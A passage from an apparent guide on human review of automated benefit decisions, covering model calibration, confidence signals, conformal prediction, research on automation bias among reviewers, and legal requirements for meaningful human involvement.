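Canada ties human involvement to the stakes in this way. Before amendments in June 2025, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making required a person to make the final decision at impact Levels III and IV, where effects are hard to reverse or permanent. The government's *Progress on AI in government* says the amendments strengthened testing and monitoring. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a duty to document each time a person overrides a system and to act on the findings. The benefits agency could use such records to see which of its mandatory reviews catch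 errors.

Under German tax law, the system's own output determines which cases a person must review. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a 2017 law allows fully automated tax assessment, but an official must manually check any case that the risk management system identifies as risky. The system looks for tax evasion, so this rule alone wouldn't send an official the returns of taxpayers who had paid too much. A deployer that copies the rule should check whether its model was built to find losses to the people it assesses or only losses to the deployer.

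### Calibration

For the remaining outputs, the model's confidence can help. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose the flagging model returns the probability that a claim is ineligible, and flags claims at 50% or above. Its confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. On the 1,000 test claims, the results might be:

| Group | Average stated confidence | Claims | Right | Observed accuracy |
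| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not flagged, more confident | 93% | 585 | 580 | 99.1% |
| Not flagged, less confident | 58% | 200 | 185 | 92.5% |
| Flagged | 84% | 215 | 80 | 37.2% |

The model's stated confidence is far too high for the claims it flags and too low for the rest. These figures would be expected if the vendor had trained it on claims of which half were ineligible. In that case, the odds of ineligibility were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 9 at the agency, so the agency can correct the model's stated odds by dividing them by nine. For example, a probability of 84% is odds of about 16 to 3, and dividing by nine gives 16 to 27, or 37%, which matches the observed accuracy.

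Two measures summarise calibration in one number. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of claims in each group. Here it is about 21 percentage points. The Brier score works on individual outputs:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)²

The result is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better.

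A calibrated model can still be useless for choosing what to review. If the flagging model gave 84.5% confidence on every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but reviewers couldn't use its scores to decide which claims to check. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar problem in a tool that turns questions into database queries. The tool's first confidence measure gave most answers the same score because every answer had already passed the same checks.

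To sort outputs for review, the agency needs a high AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that one model had a competitive Brier score in one setting, but its confidence still ranked wrong outputs poorly against right ones. A vendor should therefore report both AUC and the Brier score.

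### Getting a confidence signal from a language model

The summariser returns text without a probability, but the agency can still get a signal by asking a narrower question, such as "When did the claimant stop work?", in one of three ways.

In repeated sampling, the agency asks the model the same question ten times and counts how many answers match. Suppose six answers are "3 March", two are "the third of March" and two are "3 May". The most common wording has 60% agreement.

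*Agreement in meaning.* A second program groups answers that mean the same thing, which raises the agreement to 80%. Researchers often turn the groups into a number called semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. The example gives 0.50. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30.

*Asking the model.* The agency asks for a percentage along with the answer, or has another model rate how strongly the wording hedges.

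For whole summaries, the agency could run the summariser ten times and list the documents each version mentions. If only four of the ten versions mention a letter, a caseworker should open it.

### How reliable these signals are

Agreement in meaning has done best in several comparisons. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found it the strongest method overall on clinical questions, and it worked well even with small models. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, it was also best at separating right answers from wrong ones, while asking the model was close to chance.

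Even the best method may be weak. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.61 and 0.78 for three GPT-4.1 models, depending on the dataset. For Llama 4 Maverick, it ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.75. Semantic entropy also requires many model runs. Taking ten samples for each of 50,000 files a year means 500,000 runs. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) leaves sampling out of its comparison for this reason.

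Agreement between samples also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. All four kinds of detection method it tested had clear trouble detecting them. If the summariser always misreads a certain form, ten samples will all give the same wrong date.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is easy, but the quality of the answers varies enormously between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The best two had Brier scores of 0.103 and the worst had 0.367. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The paper stresses that the most accurate model wasn't the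 best calibrated, but its Brier score matched the best one to three decimal places. A quarter of the questions were also deliberately unknowable, which is mostly not true of claim files. Small models may be even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

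A model's hedging may be a better guide to its confidence than numbers are. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures of confidence across 80 models: a number the model stated, the probabilities of the words in its answer, and a second model's rating of hedges such as "probably". The rating of hedges was best for both calibration and ranking. With small models, though, some of its success came from the second model giving low confidence to answers that ignored the instructions, many of which were wrong. The models' confidence was also less reliable in subjects such as law and history than in mathematics, which is discouraging for an agency that applies benefits law.

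The ranking of the methods isn't settled either. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the tenth of answers with the highest stated confidence were 90% accurate, while the tenth with the most agreement across ten samples were 87% accurate. The paper's own method reached 98%. Even with that method, a person who reviewed only the least confident fifth of answers would never see half of the errors.

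Some deployers send doubtful cases to a more powerful model instead of a person. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested this on hard science questions. Sending low-agreement questions to more expensive models gave 36% accuracy at best, while using the mid-priced model for everything gave 40%. The most expensive model was overconfident and no more accurate.

The agency can calculate each signal's AUC on the 250 summaries its officers have already judged, 50 of which they rejected. It should use those results, rather than published averages, to choose a signal.

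### Split conformal prediction

With any confidence signal, someone has to decide how low is too low. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain a method that sets the cut-off from a chosen error rate. If the agency allows 10% errors, it works like this:

1. Take a random sample of 500 claims that officers have decided and that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases.
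2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the model gave the right answer 90%, the score is 0.1.
3. Sort the scores and take the 451st smallest as the cut-off. The position is (500 + 1) × 0.9 = 450.9, rounded up.
4. For a new claim, calculate the score that each possible answer would have, and keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.
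5. Send the claim to a person if both answers remain.

If the 451st score is 0.75, three new claims might come out like this:

| Probability of "ineligible" | Score for "ineligible" | Score for "eligible" | Answers that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | Eligible |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | Both, so a person decides |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | Ineligible |

The last claim goes to an officer anyway because of the mandatory rules. If the cut-off is below 0.5, no claim is left with both answers, but some are left with neither, and a person should review those too.

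A variant can help enforce the rule on cases outside the tested use. The agency scores how unusual each of 500 ordinary claims is and sets the cut-off at the 496th smallest score. A person reviews any new claim that scores above it. On average, this sends no more than 1% of ordinary claims for review, but how many unusual claims it catches depends on the scoring method.

### What the 90% guarantee means

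If new claims are exchangeable with the calibration cases, the remaining answers will include the right one at least 90% of the time on average. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the old and new claims is equally likely, as it is when all the claims are drawn at random from the same pool. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model leaves both answers on more claims, so people have to review more of them.

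The average is taken over the different sets of calibration cases that could have been drawn, so any one cut-off may do better or worse than the average. With 500 cases, a cut-off will usually achieve between about 87% and 93%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000, which typically gives 88% to 92%.

The guarantee covers all claims taken together, so the error rate can be higher among the claims that the model handles alone. Suppose both answers remain on 30% of claims, and a person reviews those. The right answer is always one of the two, so all the errors fall on the other 70%. If 10% of all claims are errors, one in seven of the claims that nobody reviews has the wrong answer.

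The guarantee can also fail completely for a subgroup. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that is always right for 90% of people and never right for the other 10%, but still achieves 90% overall. The agency could have this problem, because a method that kept only "eligible" on every claim would meet the target without catching any ineligible claims.

The remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each true answer, or for each group of claimants. This needs more calibration cases. Only about 50 of the 500 would be ineligible, so the cut-off for "ineligible" would be the 46th smallest of 50 scores. The success rate on ineligible claims could then plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

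Other ways of using confidence have the same weakness. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that acting only on a model's confident outputs can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. This approach worked better with models that were already equally accurate for every group. The agency should therefore check each group's accuracy among unreviewed claims as well as among all claims.

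Distribution shift, a difference between the cases used for testing and those the model now receives, breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. If only the mix of claims changes, for example because more young people apply, the agency can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new mix. If the law changes, the right answers change too, and officers have to decide a new set of claims for calibration. The method does not detect either change, so the agency has to monitor for both.

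### Routing the agency's claims

Suppose the agency has kept the flagging model although it missed both pass marks, and uses flags only to put claims in an officer's queue. Scaling the test results up to 50,000 claims gives the cost of reviewing each group:

| Group | Claims a year | Ineligible | Hours at 30 minutes a review | Hours per ineligible claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10,750 | 4,000 | 5,375 | 1.3 |
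| Not flagged, less confident | 10,000 | 750 | 5,000 | 6.7 |
| Not flagged, more confident | 29,250 | 250 | 14,625 | 58.5 |

All 10,750 flagged claims go to an officer under the mandatory rules. The harder choice is whether to review the less confident group as well. That would add 10,000 reviews a year and find at most 750 wrong payments, since officers will miss some in a half-hour review. On these figures, each wrong payment found would take at least 6.7 hours of review. Because the test found only 15 wrong payments among 200 claims, the true figure could plausibly be from 4 to 11 hours.

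These reviews would raise the share of ineligible claims that reach an officer from 80% to 95%. An agency with enough staff should probably do them if the average wrong payment costs the public much more than 6.7 hours of an officer's time. But this agency has about 7,000 hours a year for reviews, and the flagged claims take up 5,375 of them.

It therefore reviews the flagged claims and a random 2% of the rest, or 785 claims a year. Officers spend two hours reading each sampled claim in full, because a hurried reading would miss errors and make the model look better than it is. The sample takes 1,570 hours a year and brings the total to 6,945.

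The random reviews will catch only about 20 wrong payments, but they give the agency an unbiased estimate of missed claims. If it found 20 in the 785 reviews, the estimate would be between about 650 and 1,530 a year. If the agency instead spent the same hours on the claims the model was least confident about, it would never find the errors that the model makes with high confidence.

### Checking the cut-off on new claims

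The boundary between the 585 and the 200 claims may look better than it is if an analyst chose it after seeing where the misses fell. Suppose she tried ten ways of ranking the unflagged claims, each of which would put half of all missed claims in the confident group in the long run. On the test, each would put an average of 10 of the 20 misses there, but if the rankings vary independently, the best-looking one will put only 6 or 7 there on average. An agency that picked that ranking would expect about 330 misses a year among its confident claims and get 500.

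Results from small samples are unreliable even when researchers avoid this mistake. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) ranked 100 answers from a language model by confidence, scoring each with a statistical model that hadn't been fitted to that answer. Of the 100 answers, 62 were right, including 47 of the 50 most confident (94%). But 6 of the next 25 were right and 9 of the least confident 25, so the ranking didn't help identify right answers within the bottom half. With only 50 answers in the top half, the 94% is consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from 84% to 98%. The paper calls the analysis exploratory, and a deployer would need to repeat it on new answers before relying on the 94%.

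The agency should use one set of claims to build its confidence measure, another to choose the cut-off and a third to check the result. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* uses separate data for the first two steps. The agency can use its random reviews for the third. In a typical year, about 585 of the 785 reviews will come from the more confident group and 200 from the less confident one, the same numbers as in the original test. If officers find 12 ineligible claims in the more confident group instead of 5, the agency should choose a new cut-off and check it against the following year's reviews.

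## What experiments show about people who check AI outputs

The benefits agency plans to send all 10,750 flagged claims to officers, and 6,750 of those flags are wrong. The plan protects claimants only if officers notice that nothing is wrong with those 6,750 claims. They may not, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Several research teams have measured this bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

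### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

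Doctors offered unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The scores average all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

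The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals which suggests that it can be. Wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy well below baseline.

Experience helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy was:

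| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that even very experienced radiologists misread most of the scans when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They don't predict what happens in a clinic, because no hospital would knowingly use a product that was wrong on 30% of scans.

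### Recruiters and bankers who were told about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct a model that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

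Of the professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, as participants were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair model didn't remove bias based on nationality.

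But even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion (reluctance to take a model's advice) and found that people partly overrode the model to suit their own preferences. A high rate of overrides is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are doing their job. The agency's officers could overturn a third of all flags and still accept the ones that match their own prejudices.

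The experiment was an online game in which participants knew only six facts about each applicant. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they needed clearer guidance on when to override a model and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, which is a problem for any rule that relies on an individual reviewer to object.

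### When people and models do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
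| --- | --- | --- |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

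People usually did better with the AI's help than alone, but usually worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. One of the pooled studies gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

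Some arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Let a be the model's accuracy, k the share of right outputs that a reviewer leaves alone, and c the share of wrong outputs that she corrects:

accuracy after review = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Suppose an officer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and mistakenly overturns 10% of right ones. On 1,000 claims:

| Model's accuracy | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Accuracy after review |
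| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 180 | 70 | 81% |
| 84.5% | 93 | About 85 | 85% |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | 88.5% |

The same officer improves a weak model a lot and makes a strong one worse. With her error rates, review stops raising accuracy once the model is right on more than six outputs in seven. This is a good reason to choose carefully what she reviews. Only 37% of the agency's flags are right, and if she reviews just the flagged claims, accuracy on them rises to about 71%. (Accuracy counts a missed overpayment and a wrongly stopped benefit equally.)

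To do better, the officer has to know which outputs are wrong, which is hard with an opaque model. If a points score has counted the same savings account twice, she can see the error in the calculation. With the neural network she has only the flag and the file, so she can catch an error only if it shows in the file. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

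Sending people the outputs on which a model has low confidence isn't enough to ensure that they catch its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 such questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. One form of AI assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

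A second model can make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions, bad AI advice misled teams 1.7% of the time when their first answer was right. When two AIs gave the same wrong answer, the rate rose to over 10%. Overall, teams were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice, and their skill at the questions didn't predict their skill at using AI.

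### Whether explanations help reviewers

Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice didn't prevent this.

Some explanations make over-reliance worse. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists given the list followed its first choice 80.0% of the time,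 compared with 30.6% for those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation and 30.4% for those given step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got little more than a diagnosis. But GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but was no longer significant when the team looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. That restriction left fewer cases in which an explanation could matter. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning didn't undo the effect of a misleading answer.

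Giving reviewers references to evidence they can check is more promising. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with a Los Angeles court that decides debt cases when the defendant doesn't respond. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review case files with or without an AI assistant. The assistant marked whether the file met each legal requirement and quoted the relevant passages. Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate and 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have caught.

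This is close to what the agency's caseworkers would do with a summary that cites the claim file. The students also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Court staff have about four minutes per case, while the students had up to ten, so the staff might check fewer of the quotations.

Citations can mislead too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, then showed them a model's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors also judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and this was closely related to what they did next:

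| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign the supporting sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Still, we should expect a source that seems to support a wrong answer to persuade a careful reader.

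Another approach is to tell reviewers how far to trust each output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The method may work less well on errors that occur naturally, because the three rating models may make the same errors.

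### Making people answer first

An officer who has to record her own view before she sees the flag can't simply adopt the model's. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, and they reduced over-reliance in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The size of the benefit seems to depend on which version is used. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared versions in AI-assisted writing, and only some of the differences in over-reliance were statistically significant.

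The doctors in the Chanda study all answered before seeing the model's answer. They still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong, so committing to an answer first doesn't always stop people from being persuaded by a wrong one. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

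Having reviewers answer first also gives the deployer a record of what each reviewer thought before seeing the output, even if it doesn't change their final decisions. The deployer can then count how often reviewers switched from a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the output.

### Evidence that people lose skill

A reviewer who works with a model every day may get worse at the task itself. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. According to The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before the centres introduced AI and some after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network gives an interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage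 points for the drop.

The study is observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The analysis accounted for patients' age and sex, but patients may have differed in other ways, or the doctors may have been busier. The ASCO Post reports that examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. The AI may have made up for only part of the lost skill, or some other change may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The study also covered only one AI system.

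If the effect is real, it also weakens the evidence from randomised trials that found AI-assisted colonoscopy better. Yuichi Mori, the senior author, points out that these trials may have compared it with doctors whose unaided skills had already declined. At the agency, officers who see only flagged claims may forget what an unflagged ineligible claim looks like. The 785 unflagged claims officers read in full each year are useful practice as well as a source of data.

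### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that an opaque model and its reviewers can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

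Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next one is due or within two years of a woman's last:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
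| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening would raise the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met that goal. AusDoc's headline overstates the result, because the interval is consistent with an 18% increase. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to The ASCO Post.

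Collecting this evidence did not require anyone to explain the system's scores. Interval cancers come to light regardless of how the model and the radiologists rated the scan, so they are a much better test than whether the two agreed. The division of work probably helped too. A person still read every scan, and the model was used mainly to select which scans should get a second reader. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving AI only the parts of a task that it does better than people, but only three of the 106 experiments they analyzed had divided the work in advance.

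MASAI measured whether women ended up worse off, not how often radiologists accepted a wrong score, so it doesn't contradict the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. Few deployers can run a similar trial, because MASAI took more than 100,000 participants and its results came out over three years after the last woman joined. A vendor could replace its model several times in that period.

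### What better models may change

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, so the average scores will become outdated. As models improve, there will probably be more tasks where the AI outperforms people and human review lowers accuracy. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped doctors diagnose. *AI Consilium* reports that access made no significant difference, even though GPT-4 did well alone.

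People's tendency to accept wrong outputs is less likely to disappear. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation, long before language models existed. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial, run by the model's developers, in which adopting a wrong output made pathologists' readings worse in only 12 of 5,264 cases (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 of those cases, so pathologists were misled in one in ten of them. A low error rate can hide this tendency. A better model would make fewer errors, but pathologists wouldn't necessarily get better at catching the ones that remain. They might even get worse, since people who rarely find a mistake have less reason to keep looking.

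### Whether requiring review can do harm

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make flawed systems look safe. People often can't do the required checking, so errors get through, yet the rule helps an agency justify software it couldn't otherwise defend. When someone is harmed, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the output. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites Green's work as evidence that oversight often becomes a formality.

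The benefits agency has done roughly what Green describes. Its flagging model missed both pass marks, but the agency kept it because officers would review every flag. If officers wrongly confirmed 30% of the 6,750 wrong flags, they would sign decisions against about 2,000 eligible claimants a year.

Human review can work if someone designs it for the task and measures the result, as in the Los Angeles and Swedish trials. The Parliament Magazine reports that child welfare experts in the UK corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. But it also reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they had used the algorithm repeatedly and been told how it worked. Success in one setting is therefore weak evidence that review will work in another. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU AI Act, concludes that people should monitor AI only where there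 is proof that they prevent harm in that particular case.

That standard answers much of Green's objection, since an agency could no longer defend a poor model by having a person review its output. It doesn't settle whether the agency should use such a model at all, because even excellent reviewers can't justify a system with a bad purpose. To meet Walter's standard, the agency would have to find out how many wrong flags its officers overturn, and do so before any flag can affect a payment.

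## Setting up human review and testing that it works

The benefits agency has to set up the review before it can test how many wrong flags its officers overturn. The law is a sensible place to start, because in several countries a decision counts as made by a human only if the officer who signed it had real influence on it.

### What the law counts as human involvement

The GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organizations to avoid this restriction by having a person sign off at the end. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's flag could count as the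 decision if officers rely heavily on it, even though an officer signs every letter. The court set no numerical threshold for reliance.

IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for breaking the rule, because its software deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings with no person involved. Uber says it ended these practices by 2022 and will appeal, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The case doesn't show how much review would have been enough, because the regulator says there was none.

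The UK replaced its version of the rule on February 5, 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may make many such decisions, provided they tell people about them and let them respond, ask for a person to intervene, and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as medical records, which a benefits agency often holds. An organisation with only a token review may therefore break the law without knowing it, because it assumed it didn't need these safeguards and never set them up.

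The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that recruitment software was often making decisions that most employers thought it only supported. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green, and a manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. Likewise, if an agency officer read housing claims carefully but clicked through disability claims, only the housing claims would have had a human review.

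The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), covers vendors' tools as well as those an organisation builds itself. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published that November, still listed the regulator's AI and automated-decision guidance as forthcoming. Ministers can define meaningful human involvement by regulation, so a UK deployer should expect the details to change. Decisions outside the rule on automated decisions may need human review under other laws, according to LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026).

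The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and its deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its outputs, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the list in Article 14 too vague to determine whether oversight works in a particular case. They studied the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024.

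Canada's requirements for human involvement and staff training increase with a system's impact level. In the April 2023 text of its directive, the Government of Canada required no direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, it required specific points at which a person could intervene, and a person had to make the final decision. Level I had no training requirement, Level II required documentation, and Level III required courses. Level IV added recurring courses and a way to verify that staff had completed them. These requirements predate the 2025 amendments, so departments should check the current text.

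In the United States, federal agencies cannot avoid the other controls by adding a human reviewer. Under M-25-21, a memorandum from the Executive Office of the President, a use of AI can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The agency must still test the model, train the people who operate it and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe that limits serious harm.

### What a reviewer needs

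None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so the agency has to choose one and design a review that can reach it. Sterz and colleagues argue that people can oversee a system effectively only if they have power over it or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. They reached these conditions by argument and didn't test them in an experiment. But it is easy to see how a review fails without any one of them. For the agency's officers, they translate into something like this:

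| What the officer needs | Design choice | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to change the outcome | She can overturn a flag herself, and can escalate a hard claim to a senior officer | About 540 hours a year, if 5% of flags go up and take an hour each |
| Access to the evidence | She records her own view of the file before she sees the model's score or reasons | About 900 hours, at five minutes a claim |
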